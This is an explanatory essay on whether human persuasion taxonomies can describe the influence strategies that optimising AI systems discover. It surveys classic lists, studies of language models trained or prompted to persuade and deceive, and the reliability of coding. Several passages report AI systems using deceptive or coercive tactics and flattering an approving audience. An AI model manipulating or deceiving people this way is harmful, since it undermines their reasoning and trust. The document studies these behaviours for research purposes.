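# Can human persuasion taxonomies describe the influence strategies that AI systems discover?

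## Background: persuasion, strategies and optimisation

A persuasion taxonomy is a list of named and defined ways of influencing people. The best known comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose six principles are reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Social psychologists and communication researchers developed these taxonomies to describe how people influence one another. Researchers now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that engineers train to change people's choices or opinions, leaving the systems to find a method by trial and error. Whether the taxonomies fit the methods those systems find is an open question.

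A salesperson who says "only two left" is using scarcity, which *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational persuasion, defines as the increased value that people place on limited resources or information. Anyone who has seen Cialdini's list of persuasion principles can recognise the tactic. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by contrast, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program whose strategy has no everyday name. The program gave people small rewards for pressing either of two buttons, and timed the rewards so that people came to favour one button although both carried the same number of rewards.

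However, a tactic can lack an everyday name and still fit into a taxonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* opens with ten tactics that one person might try on another, and several have common names, such as "guilt trip" and "gaslighting". The entry gives no common name for another of the ten, doing someone a small favour before asking for something, but this tactic fits under Cialdini's principle of reciprocity.

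### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Bozdag and colleagues use a working definition of persuasion from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who describes it as a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person keeps freedom of choice. The button program fits this definition badly. People remain free to press either button, but the program sends no message in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear who intended the particular pattern of rewards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the term in a wider sense, for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This sense suits AI systems better because it covers influence without words, and because the goal that engineers set in training can direct the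 influence even where nobody planned the method.

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which works only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasises influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. Nagging can fit the first account but not the second, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups their accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes familiar tactics that each account misses.

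Coercion changes a person's options rather than their reasoning. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, adopt a definition in which the coercer reduces the target's acceptable choices to one and relies on the target to choose sensibly. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and both Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from taking a flight can talk about recent plane crashes.

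The same listed strategy can fall on either side of these distinctions. A seller who says "only two left" appeals to scarcity whether or not the claim is true, but a seller who knows it is false is also lying. We therefore cannot tell from a tactic's category alone whether it is legitimate, or from the label "manipulative" how it works.

### Strategies and the receivers they work on

In persuasion, a sender tries to influence a receiver. The terms come from economics, where a sender decides what information to reveal and a receiver updates its beliefs and acts on them. Either can be a person or an AI system. In the experiments in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), both are language models, which are programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time.

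A persuasion strategy is a repeatable way of acting on a receiver that makes a chosen belief or action more likely. A sentence that worked once by luck is not a strategy, because it is not repeatable. Strategies can involve more than talk, since a sender can also choose the order in which options appear, or delay or withhold news. Showing that a strategy makes a belief or action more likely requires a comparison with what the receiver would have believed or done anyway, which is hard to establish.

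A strategy works because the receiver has a susceptibility, a regular way of responding that the sender can exploit. For example, people tend to want what is running out, and the salesperson's line depends on this. Receivers differ a great deal in their susceptibilities. Cheng and You had one model, DeepSeek-R1, argue for a range of claims to several receiver models, and measured each receiver's stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". A single message moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23. Because the sender was the same, most of that gap has to come from the receivers. An AI receiver may well have susceptibilities that no person shares, and a list compiled from human cases would not include them.

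### How a system arrives at a strategy nobody wrote down

An optimising system is one whose behaviour engineers adjust by repeated trial to raise a score. They start with an objective, which has to be a number. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their program, which they call an adversary, a point whenever the receiver did what the adversary was supposed to bring about. The score did not depend on how the adversary brought it about.

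Optimisation also requires a set of possible actions. The adversary could decide which choices to reward and what the receiver would see next, within a budget that stopped it from rewarding the desired choice every time. A language model has a far larger set, because it can write any text. The actions that engineers include in the set limit what the system can find. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), for example, describes a program trained to select among persuasion strategies while asking for donations. Such a program can learn which strategy to use on whom, and when. It might find an unfamiliar sequence of strategies, but each one will come from the set it was given.

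The system then needs a receiver to practise on for a very large number of attempts. Dezfouli and colleagues judged that training directly on people was unfeasible, because people respond slowly and the method needs too many samples. Instead, they recorded people doing the task without interference and fitted a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then froze the network and trained the adversary on it as a simulated receiver, meaning a model that stands in for a person. The adversary interacted with real people only after training.

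In each round of training, the adversary acts, the simulated receiver responds, the response produces a score, and the training procedure changes the adversary slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. After enough rounds, the adversary settles into a way of behaving that no engineer specified, and the engineers may have to study the finished program to learn what it is doing.

Search on this scale finds options that a human designer would not think to try. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* calculates that a simple version of the button task, with 100 rounds and 25 rewards for each button, has about 6 × 10^46 possible fixed timetables. In simulations with an artificial chooser, the optimised timetable drew 64 per cent of choices to the favoured button, against 55 per cent for one based on rules of thumb. But the optimisation used an accurate model of the chooser. With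 the wrong model, the figure fell to 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

A strategy that a system finds in simulation may fail on people because it exploits a quirk that only the simulated receiver has. Some researchers try to make simulated receivers more like people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models learn to update their beliefs as mathematical models of human judgement do, including models in which a person gives too much or too little weight to new evidence. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to test on people, reasoning that the quality of a test with simulated users depends on the quality of the simulation.

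### Reinforcement learning and outcome-only reward

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. The system has no correct actions to copy, so it has to try different ones, including some that have not worked so far, and keep those that lead to higher reward.

One common version, used to train DeepSeek-R1, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a sender writes four messages to the same receiver, and they shift the receiver's stance by 0, 0, 1 and 3 points. The procedure subtracts the average, 1, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 1.2. The best message then scores about +1.6, the two failures about −0.8 each and the remaining message zero. Training makes the wording of the best message more probable and that of the failures less so. The arithmetic would be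 the same whether the best message was a careful argument, a flattering remark or a string of odd phrases that happened to work.

A reward is outcome-only if it depends on how far the receiver moved, regardless of how the sender moved it. Cheng and You used such a reward, calculated as the value to the sender of the receiver's final stance minus the value the sender could have expected from the receiver's initial beliefs. Training a small language model on this reward, with Llama-3.1-8B as the simulated receiver, raised the receiver's average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points over three rounds of conversation, but made almost no difference when the model sent only one message. Training also raised the average shift for Mistral-7B, which the model had not been trained against, from 1.34 points to between 1.58 and 1.67, depending on the training method.

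Cheng and You take this transfer as a sign that the model had learned more than one receiver's quirks. That seems fair, but all the receivers were language models and could share quirks. Cheng and You also had 45 people read transcripts and judge whether the simulated receiver's changes of mind were reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade these participants.

The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards the sender after every turn, according to how the simulated receiver's belief has just changed, whereas other methods wait until the conversation ends. This "process reward" is still outcome-only in the sense relevant here, because it too measures the change in the receiver's belief and ignores how the sender produced it.

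When every attempt at a reasoning problem fails, outcome-only reward gives a system nothing to learn from because the scores do not differ (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Training can strengthen a strategy only after the system has tried it at least once, or tried something close enough to earn partial credit. The system's starting point therefore matters a good deal, and language models start with training on human writing.

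### Imitation and optimisation

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to imitate an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, by predicting what comes next. This is enough to produce influence that no designer asked for. Carroll and colleagues point out that novels and internet posts are full of manipulation, which a model can learn along with everything else. But this stage penalises any departure from what the human writer wrote, so it would not favour a more effective way of persuading people that nobody had ever used.

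A system rewarded for results gets no extra reward for resembling a person. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied this idea to mathematics and programming, arguing that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better, "non-human-like" routes. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for correct final answers and a fixed layout, without constraining the reasoning in between. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Some of the reasoning that emerged was odd, such as passages that mixed English and Chinese. But much of it still resembled human practice, although the model was free to depart from it. The model checked its work, reconsidered, and began to write "wait" a lot.

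Persuasion differs from mathematics in that a confident tone can sway the receiver, whereas it has no effect on a program that checks answers to equations. Carroll and colleagues discuss how models that learn from human approval may sound authoritative even when they are wrong, because that tone wins over the people who rate them. Many language models are trained first by imitation and then by reward, so these two contrasting pressures can act on the same system.

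Only the second pressure gives a system an incentive to go beyond human practice. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive loosely as a behaviour's power to raise the reward that a system receives in training. They stress that a system may never act on an incentive, because training was too short or settled on an adequate alternative. Engineers also often discourage large departures from the starting model. Cheng and You did this with a small penalty, which keeps the trained sender somewhat closer to the human text on which the starting model was trained. Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether a given system has found something outside human practice.

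The answer also depends on what it means for a list to "capture" a strategy. Someone could correctly file the timed rewards under "incentives" and still be unable to explain why one timetable works and another with the same number of rewards does not. "Capture" can mean that some category applies, that independent coders choose the same category, that the category predicts the strategy's effect, or that it identifies the cause of that effect. A list may do well on one of these and badly on another.

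## How persuasion taxonomies were made and what they contain

The way researchers build a list of persuasion strategies limits what the list can contain. Some worked from existing theory, some asked people how they would persuade a friend, and Cialdini took jobs in sales. The lists that researchers now apply to AI borrow heavily from this older work and have some of the same problems.

### Theory and questionnaires

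Boster (1977) points out in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* that a persuader has a practically endless choice of messages in any situation. Anyone who studies persuasion therefore has to sort messages into a manageable number of kinds. Early schemes had few categories. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, for instance, distinguished only messages that rely on the persuader's power, attractiveness or credibility. Two sociologists, Marwell and Schmitt (1967), proposed the most detailed scheme of the period in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*. They set out to bring earlier work together and produced a "preliminary list" meant to cover a wide range of the ways people get others to comply.

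The list has sixteen techniques, many of them in positive and negative pairs. The sender can promise to reward the target for complying or threaten to punish the target for refusing. In "positive expertise", the sender says that complying will bring a reward because of "the nature of things", as when a father tells his son that studying now will lead to an exciting job. Other techniques appeal to a debt, to morality or to the opinion of people whom the target values. A few involve actions as well as words. In "pre-giving", the sender rewards the target before asking for anything, and in "aversive stimulation", the sender keeps punishing the target until the target gives in.

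To show that the list was general, Marwell and Schmitt wrote one message for each of the 16 techniques in each of four imaginary situations, and asked 608 undergraduates which of the 64 messages they would use. The students could reject a technique but not add one. Later researchers applied the list to eleven more situations and found a suitable message for every technique in each one. Boster takes this as evidence that the list applies widely, but finding a message for every technique doesn't show that the list covers every message people use.

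Boster also noticed that the categories overlap. If the father says that his son's friends would be proud of him for doing well in mathematics, he is using "positive esteem", but he is also pointing to a good consequence of studying, which is "positive expertise". Marwell and Schmitt had tried to simplify the list with factor analysis, a statistical method that here grouped techniques by whether the same students tended to accept them. Boster objected that this reveals differences between persuaders, and that whether two techniques are of the same kind is a question of logic. When he reanalysed the answers, a single dimension accounted for them. Students seemed to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant a message would be for the listener, and to reject any message that fell below their own ethical threshold. The questionnaire may therefore have measured how nice people were willing to be, which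 is little evidence of how the techniques work.

The communication researchers Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin asked people to describe in their own words what they would do in a persuasive situation, and derived the categories from the answers rather than from theory. They argue in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) that a list built this way is more valid and reliable. Their fourteen strategies include hinting, deceit, explaining one's reasons and simply asking, none of which has its own category among Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen. Someone who starts from theories of power, as Marwell and Schmitt did, could easily overlook simply asking.

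What people say they would do can differ from what they do. *Compliance gaining message selection* (1988) compared three ways of analysing answers to checklists of messages, and found that only one corresponded to people's actual behaviour. People answering open questions also cannot report tactics they don't know they are using.

### Cialdini's field observation

Cialdini watched professionals instead of relying on self-reports. During three years of research, he sold used cars, advertising and door-to-door products and made cold calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salesmen Warned of Long-Term Damage From Sleazy Sales Techniques* (1989). He also interviewed marketers, infiltrated training sessions for sales jobs and studied the tactics of recruiters and fundraisers, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business (2007).

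In a chapter he co-wrote, Cialdini defends this method with an evolutionary argument. Over time, people whose living depends on getting others to agree will keep the procedures that work best and drop the rest. A careful observer can then infer from the surviving procedures the principles that lead people to agree. Cialdini identified six principles, and professionals seemed to base most of their psychological influence attempts on them.

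This process resembles the training of an optimising system, because both involve trying many things and keeping what works. However, salespeople can only try tactics that they can think of and perform in front of a customer. Cialdini also looked for the techniques that professionals most often used and taught. If a salesman had an effective habit of timing that nobody, including him, had noticed, it would probably never have been taught in a training session.

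The six principles differ in kind from Marwell and Schmitt's techniques. As Bozdag and colleagues summarise them, they include the impulse to return favours, the drive to act in line with past commitments and the tendency to follow others when uncertain. These are tendencies in the person being persuaded, so they are closer to susceptibilities than to strategies, and a persuader can exploit each one in many ways. That makes the list look more complete than an equally long list of techniques. A trick nobody has seen before can still count as reciprocity if it works through the impulse to return favours.

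Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, to his original six, according to the host of an interview published by Paychex (2021). In *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein organise the research differently, around three goals people have: to see the world accurately, to keep up good relationships and to think well of themselves.

Psychologists disagree about how many techniques Cialdini's six principles cover. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, considers them a poor fit for techniques that rely on emotions, on self-regard or on suddenly putting people into a thoughtless state. One example is the "emotional see-saw", in which the sender makes a request just after the receiver's fear has given way to relief. Cialdini believes that his principles cover all or most techniques. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers also disagree about why particular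 techniques work, and assigning a technique to a principle means taking a side. Dolinski therefore arranges his book mainly by technique and sets out the competing explanations for each.

Dolinski says that he and his colleagues rarely invent persuasion techniques, though people tend to assume that he devises them in a laboratory. They observe a trick in use, such as a shoe salesman pretending he can't find the right size and then returning with the last pair, and run experiments to find out whether it works and why. He credits most of the tricks to anonymous practitioners over thousands of years.

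### Ten strategies for asking for a donation

Computer scientists needed categories that annotators could attach to individual sentences in a conversation. An influential set comes from PersuasionForGood, a collection of online dialogues that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Seven of the set's ten strategies are appeals, in which the persuader can appeal to logic, appeal to emotion, appeal to the charity's credibility, make a small request that prepares the way for a larger one ("foot-in-the-door"), tell a personal story, say that they will donate too ("self-modelling"), or explain how to donate. The other three are questions about the other person's knowledge of the charity, their views on donating or their own experiences.

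The questions are a useful addition because older lists paid little attention to what persuaders do before they make their case. But the set is tied to its task, since "donation information" has no obvious use in a courtroom or a house sale, and all ten categories describe what people did in text conversations lasting a few minutes.

### Kellermann and Cole's critique

By the 1990s there were many lists of persuasion strategies. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64, according to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion methods. In their 1994 article, which has "taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion" in its title, they argued that the categories overlapped, that their definitions were unclear and that there was no good reason to think the lists were complete. Overlapping categories and unclear definitions mean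 that two careful coders can classify the same message differently. Incompleteness is harder to fix, because merging 820 strategies into 64 removes duplicates but cannot add a strategy that was missing from all the original lists.

O'Keefe replied in the same year that researchers should describe messages by their features instead of sorting them into strategies. In *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, O'Keefe (2003) argues against defining a type of message by its effect. If a "fear appeal" is any message that frightens people, then a gruesome warning that leaves everyone calm is not a fear appeal, and a writer cannot learn what to put in one from a study showing that fear appeals persuade. O'Keefe would define the message by something in the text, such as a vivid description of an injury, and measure the audience's fear separately. Researchers can then test whether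 the description causes fear and whether the fear accounts for the persuasion. He compares such features to message length, which does not depend on how readers react.

Kellermann (2004), in *A Goal-Directed Approach to Gaining Compliance*, examines how the goal of a request constrains the way people pursue it, because different goals threaten "face", roughly a person's public self-image, in different ways. Both proposals are meant to explain why people say what they say, or why it works. Neither gives researchers a tidy set of labels, which may be why AI researchers still mostly use lists.

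### The 42-strategy list

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) include one of the longest lists in current use in the appendix to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They extended a 2024 list by Zeng and colleagues and used the result to label messages from language models they had trained to persuade. It has 31 strategies that they call aligned, meaning acceptable, and 11 misaligned ones, which they divide into distortive and coercive. The definitions are short and are based on quite different principles.

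| Strategy | Definition, in brief | What the definition depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based persuasion | Supporting a claim with data, statistics and facts | The content of the message |
| Favor | Doing something for someone in the hope of a return | The relation between sender and receiver |
| Foot-in-the-door | Making a small request before a larger one | The order of the messages |
| Priming | Using small cues to activate thoughts, often unconsciously | The effect on the receiver |
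| Confirmation bias | Presenting information that fits existing beliefs | What the receiver already believes |
| False information | Influencing people with untrue or misleading claims | The facts |
| Threats | Using threats or negative consequences to influence behaviour | Whether the pressure is wrong |

These principles overlap. A charity might send a free pen (a favour), quote some statistics (evidence-based persuasion) and ask for a signature before it asks for money (foot-in-the-door). Wei and colleagues allow for this by recording every strategy that appears in a conversation. But their coder, which is another language model, needs different information for each category. It can recognise statistics from a single sentence, but it needs the whole conversation to recognise foot-in-the-door and some knowledge of the receiver to recognise confirmation bias. Priming is an example of what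 O'Keefe warned about, because its definition refers to an effect that the coder cannot see in the text.

The division between acceptable and unacceptable strategies can also make labelling partly a moral judgement. "Negative emotion appeal", which includes the use of fear, is classed as acceptable and "Threats" as unacceptable, but both definitions mention negative consequences. If a prosecutor warns a juror that an acquittal will lead to another murder, either label could apply, and the choice depends partly on whether the warning seems morally acceptable.

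The same label can also mean different things in different lists. For Cialdini, reciprocity is the impulse to return a favour. In the 42-strategy list, "favor" covers that impulse, and "reciprocity" means adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking. Two studies could both report that a model uses reciprocity but be describing unrelated behaviour.

Wei and colleagues studied a setting in which one model plays a prosecutor and another plays a juror who reports a probability of conviction after each message. To describe how models behaved in this setting, they adapted Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, mainly by replacing the category "exploiting weakness" with three others. "Belief coercion" means dictating the probability or decision the receiver should reach. "Authority impersonation" means issuing an order in the voice of an official entitled to give it. "Procedural manipulation"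 means misstating the rules of the decision, for example by telling a juror that the defence has to prove innocence.

This shows that researchers can extend a list to cover what AI systems do. But the new categories are not really finer versions of the old one, which was about taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. Playing on a juror's loneliness, for example, would have counted as "exploiting weakness" but now has no obvious place. Wei and colleagues say that they do not claim to cover all forms of misaligned persuasion, and that they chose forms prominent in earlier lists or relevant to their setting.

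### A list drawn from the output of language models

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with 3,360 short arguments written by twenty language models from four families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek). The arguments addressed contested issues, such as whether to restrict emotional AI companions, and the models' instructions encouraged them to deceive. Two people and three language models then read each argument, named its main deceptive pattern, explained it and quoted the passage that showed it. No language model coded text from its own family, because its coding might just have reproduced its own tendencies.

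Experts merged the results into 79 candidate strategies. They then kept only those that appealed to reasoning, emotion or credibility, which is Aristotle's division of rhetoric, and that also involved falsifying, concealing or blurring information, which are the forms of deception in an existing theory. After further merging, eight strategies remained:

- information manipulation, such as an invented statistic
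- logical fallacies
- topic manipulation, such as attacking a distorted version of the opposing view
- uncertainty exploitation, which keeps a claim vague and leaves others to disprove it
- emotional manipulation
- appeal to social norms
- manipulative framing
- authority misuse, such as a made-up quotation from a Nobel laureate.

All eight patterns are familiar from human argument, which is some evidence that models asked to deceive do so in human ways. One would expect this of systems that learned from human text and received no reward for changing a reader's mind. Yeo and colleagues' method weakens this evidence, though. They worked from the data because theory alone might miss strategies unique to language models, but they then used theory to decide which patterns to keep. This would have removed any pattern that persuaded without a recognisable appeal to reasoning, emotion or credibility.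 They also named only the main pattern in each argument, which could hide an unusual combination of ordinary ones.

The experts' agreement was fairly high, between 0.76 and 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The lowest score comes from merging the first labels, when the experts counted two labels as agreeing if they decided after discussion that the labels meant the same thing. These scores measure how consistently the experts built the list, not how consistently other people would apply the eight categories to new messages.

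Yeo and colleagues also tested their categories on people, a step that makers of persuasion taxonomies often leave to others. They had a model write new arguments that each used a single strategy, and 602 participants rated their agreement with ten claims before and after reading an argument about each. When the argument opposed the participant's view, information manipulation moved opinion in the intended direction in 69.7 per cent of cases, and uncertainty exploitation did so in 57.3 per cent. Only these two of the eight strategies produced significantly larger shifts than honest, factual arguments, and the other six could not be distinguished from honest argument in this comparison. Knowing an argument's category therefore helps somewhat in predicting its effect.

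Interviews with ten more participants suggest that even the most effective category may not describe what persuaded people. One participant dismissed a statistic as "too absurdly high" but said the situation seemed possible without the numbers. Another doubted the figures but still moved from strong opposition to neutrality. A plausible story about causes seems to have swayed them, and honest arguments can also contain such stories.

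### Assumptions that the lists share

These lists were made by different methods in different decades, but nearly all assume a sender who intends to persuade. In the 42-strategy list, a favour counts as a strategy because the sender hopes for something in return. Yeo and colleagues discarded candidates that did not involve intentional distortion. An optimising system's training objective can often substitute for an intention. But the objective specifies only a result, so it cannot do so where a definition depends on what the sender knows or hopes.

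The lists also depend on an observer being able to recognise the attempt by reading or watching it. They cover more than words, since Marwell and Schmitt included rewards and punishments, and Dolinski discusses touch and gaze. But each case involves an episode that someone can identify and label. Dezfouli and colleagues' button program, which steered people by timing small rewards, has no such episode, because each reward looks like any other and the influence lies in a pattern across many rounds. The closest listed technique is "pre-giving", which means rewarding someone before making a request, but the program never makes a request.

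Finally, the lists contain tactics that people could carry out, because nearly all the lists started with what people did, said they would do or had written about. But people can carry out some tactics that they would struggle to find themselves. A person could follow the program's timetable if someone handed them a printed copy, but finding a good timetable among an astronomical number of alternatives is much harder. Until somebody has found and used a tactic, psychologists can't observe it in a salesroom and students can't report it on a questionnaire.

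## What it means for a taxonomy to capture a strategy

A taxonomy can capture a strategy in four senses, each harder to satisfy than the one before. Coverage is the share of observed influence attempts that fit some category, and reliability is how much independent coders agree on the category. Predictive validity is how well the category predicts the effect on the receiver. Explanation requires the category to name the cause of the effect, so that removing that cause removes the effect.

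A taxonomy can have full coverage and still be unreliable. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three language models label the persuaders' turns in PersuasionForGood, a collection of dialogues about donating to Save the Children. One model labelled all 10,600 turns, but all three models chose the same label for only 34 per cent of them.

A category that coders can apply reliably may not predict how persuasive a message is. For example, coders should easily agree on whether a message discusses the other side's arguments. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices like this one. Across 107 comparisons, messages that discussed opposing arguments were on average as persuasive as messages that did not.

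A category can also predict an effect without explaining it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI and human advisors argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When an AI advisor acknowledged the other person's view before correcting it ("I see why you'd think that, but..."), its odds of success were 61 per cent lower. But advisors probably acknowledge people's views more when they meet resistance, and the association was no longer significant once Jones and colleagues controlled for the person's resistance and the advisor's other tactics. The result therefore doesn't show that acknowledging people's views puts them off.

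### Catch-all categories

A taxonomy can cover every turn of a conversation if it includes a category called "other". The list that Petrova and colleagues used has 41 persuasion strategies and nine labels for the rest of the conversation, including "Non-persuasive Other". The main model used this label 608 times, more often than 37 of the 41 strategies. Many of those turns are probably small talk, but a tactic that did not look like persuasion would also get this label, and coverage would still be 100 per cent.

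Some catch-all categories have more informative names, such as "exploiting weakness", which Wei and colleagues replaced when they adapted an earlier list. Every persuasion strategy works through some susceptibility in the receiver, and one can describe almost any susceptibility as a weakness. The button program exploits a weakness for well-timed rewards, a flatterer exploits vanity, and one could say that an honest scientist exploits a weakness for statistics. If coders read the category this broadly, it will fit any strategy that works, so they learn nothing from finding that it fits a new one.

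Psychiatrists have had the same problem with eating disorders. An earlier edition of the main American diagnostic manual had a leftover category called "eating disorder not otherwise specified", for cases that met the criteria for neither anorexia nor bulimia. Fairburn and Bohn (2005) reported in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)* that this was the most common eating disorder in routine practice, yet researchers had barely studied it and had not studied its treatment at all. Patients often moved from one diagnosis to another. Fairburn and Cooper (2007), in *Thinking afresh about the classification of eating disorders*, doubted that these patients were recovering from one disorder and developing another, and attributed the changes to arbitrary boundaries between the categories.

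Revising the list helped only partly. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* applied the old and new editions of the manual to a small group of people with obesity. The leftover category held 93 per cent of eating disorder cases under the old edition and 66 per cent under the new one. A third of the cases still in that category matched none of the new edition's examples.

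If a large share of cases falls under one label, the category may therefore be too broad, although a persuader may simply use one strategy most of the time. The category may also be too broad if cases with the same label have very different effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured this variation with prediction intervals, which give the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. The table shows five of the 30 choices they examined. The differences are correlations, where zero means that the two versions were equally persuasive and a positive number means that the version named first was more persuasive.

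| Versions compared | Number of results | Average difference | Likely range for the next study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing opposing arguments or ignoring them | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Humorous or serious | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| "Disrupt-then-reframe" or the reframing alone | 14 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

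A stronger threat helps slightly on average, but in the next campaign it could help a lot or backfire badly. The direction of the effect was similarly uncertain for 28 of the 30 choices. One exception is disrupt-then-reframe, in which the persuader briefly confuses the listener with an odd phrase, such as a price in pennies, and then gives a reason to agree. This instruction is much more specific than "be funny", which may be why its effects are so consistent. But "that's not all", in which the seller improves an offer before the customer has replied, is also specific, and its likely effects range from −0.20 to 0.48.

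Dividing broad categories into narrower ones hardly helped when O'Keefe and Hoeken tried it. They looked separately at particular audiences and kinds of message, such as satire for people with little involvement in the topic. With two such conditions specified, 99 per cent of the intervals still included effects in both directions. Perhaps nobody has found the right subdivisions yet, or perhaps much depends on how well written each message is.

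### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often measure reliability with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same fixed points as Krippendorff's alpha, 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Correcting for chance makes a big difference for rare categories. Two coders working with Jones and colleagues agreed in 96 per cent of conversations on whether the persuader had given up the argument. But persuaders seldom gave up, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 92 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.48.

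Kappa can stop being useful when a category is extremely rare. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, it was sometimes zero, negative or undefined even though the coders mostly agreed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither coder found a single case of "negative fabrication", so kappa was undefined, while an alternative measure showed perfect agreement (1.00). A high overall kappa can also hide low kappas for rare categories. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), kappa was 0.85 when all the coders' decisions were pooled, but the average across categories was 0.60. A strategy that an AI system has only just discovered may well be rare, so these problems matter when judging whether a taxonomy can capture it.

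Researchers can also raise agreement between coders in ways that make a list less likely to capture new strategies. Jones and colleagues started with 50 candidate strategies, dropped those that coders could not apply consistently and merged the remaining 25 into 14 categories. This gave them usable data, but the process is likely to drop a strategy that puzzles coders. They acknowledge that they developed the list on conversations with AI persuaders, so it may miss strategies that are common among people.

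Discussion between coders can also raise agreement. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a collection of articles labelled for propaganda techniques, in which agreement on a related measure rose from 0.24–0.28 to 0.39–0.74 after the coders settled their differences with a third person. Some of that gain presumably reflects better labels, but some may just reflect coders adopting one another's interpretations.

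Language models now do much of this coding. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two models labelling persuasion strategies agreed with each other more than two people did, with a kappa of 0.82 compared with 0.66. The models may have applied the definitions more consistently, or they may have made the same mistakes.

Even a perfect kappa doesn't show whether a strategy is missing from the taxonomy, because coders can only choose among the categories it lists. Two coders who both filed the button program's rewards under "incentives" would agree completely, but neither would have recorded the timing of the rewards.

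### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes 1,000 messages, each to a different person, and researchers measure how far each person's opinion moves. Coders label each message with one of twenty strategies or leave it unlabelled. They label 960 messages, 400 of them as "evidence-based persuasion".

The taxonomy covers 96 per cent of the messages, but more than 40 per cent of the labelled ones are in one category. The researchers should therefore check whether those 400 messages have much in common besides the label, and whether their effects are similar. They should also read the 40 unlabelled messages, although a new strategy could just as easily be hidden among the 400.

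Next, two coders independently judge whether each message tells a personal story. They agree on 90 per cent of messages. Each coder answers "yes" for about 18 per cent, so by chance they would both say "yes" about 3 per cent of the time and both say "no" about 67 per cent of the time, for a chance agreement of 70 per cent. Kappa measures how far the coders get from chance to perfect agreement, and here it is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.67. This shows that the coders have a fairly similar idea of what a personal story is. It doesn't show whether stories persuade anyone or how reliable the other nineteen categories are.

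The researchers then try to predict how far each person moved. On messages not used to fit the predictions, the labels explain 2 per cent of the variation, while a language model that reads the full text explains 10 per cent. The text must therefore contain predictive information that the labels leave out. Some of this could be a strategy missing from the list, but it could also be the topic, the clarity of the writing or how skilfully a message uses a listed strategy.

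The other 90 per cent of the variation may still be predictable. Much of it may come from differences between readers, and a better model might predict more of it from the text. None of these figures identifies a cause. To find out whether the personal stories changed people's minds, the researchers would have to remove them, keep the rest of each message as similar as possible and test the new versions on new people.

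### How well do categories predict effects?

Labels also predict little in real studies. Petrova and colleagues combined Cialdini's principles with Marwell and Schmitt's techniques and some later work, and grouped the resulting 41 strategies into 11 categories. They then tested whether each category's presence in a dialogue was associated with a donation. People donated in 54 per cent of the 1,017 dialogues, and no single category showed a statistically significant association after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

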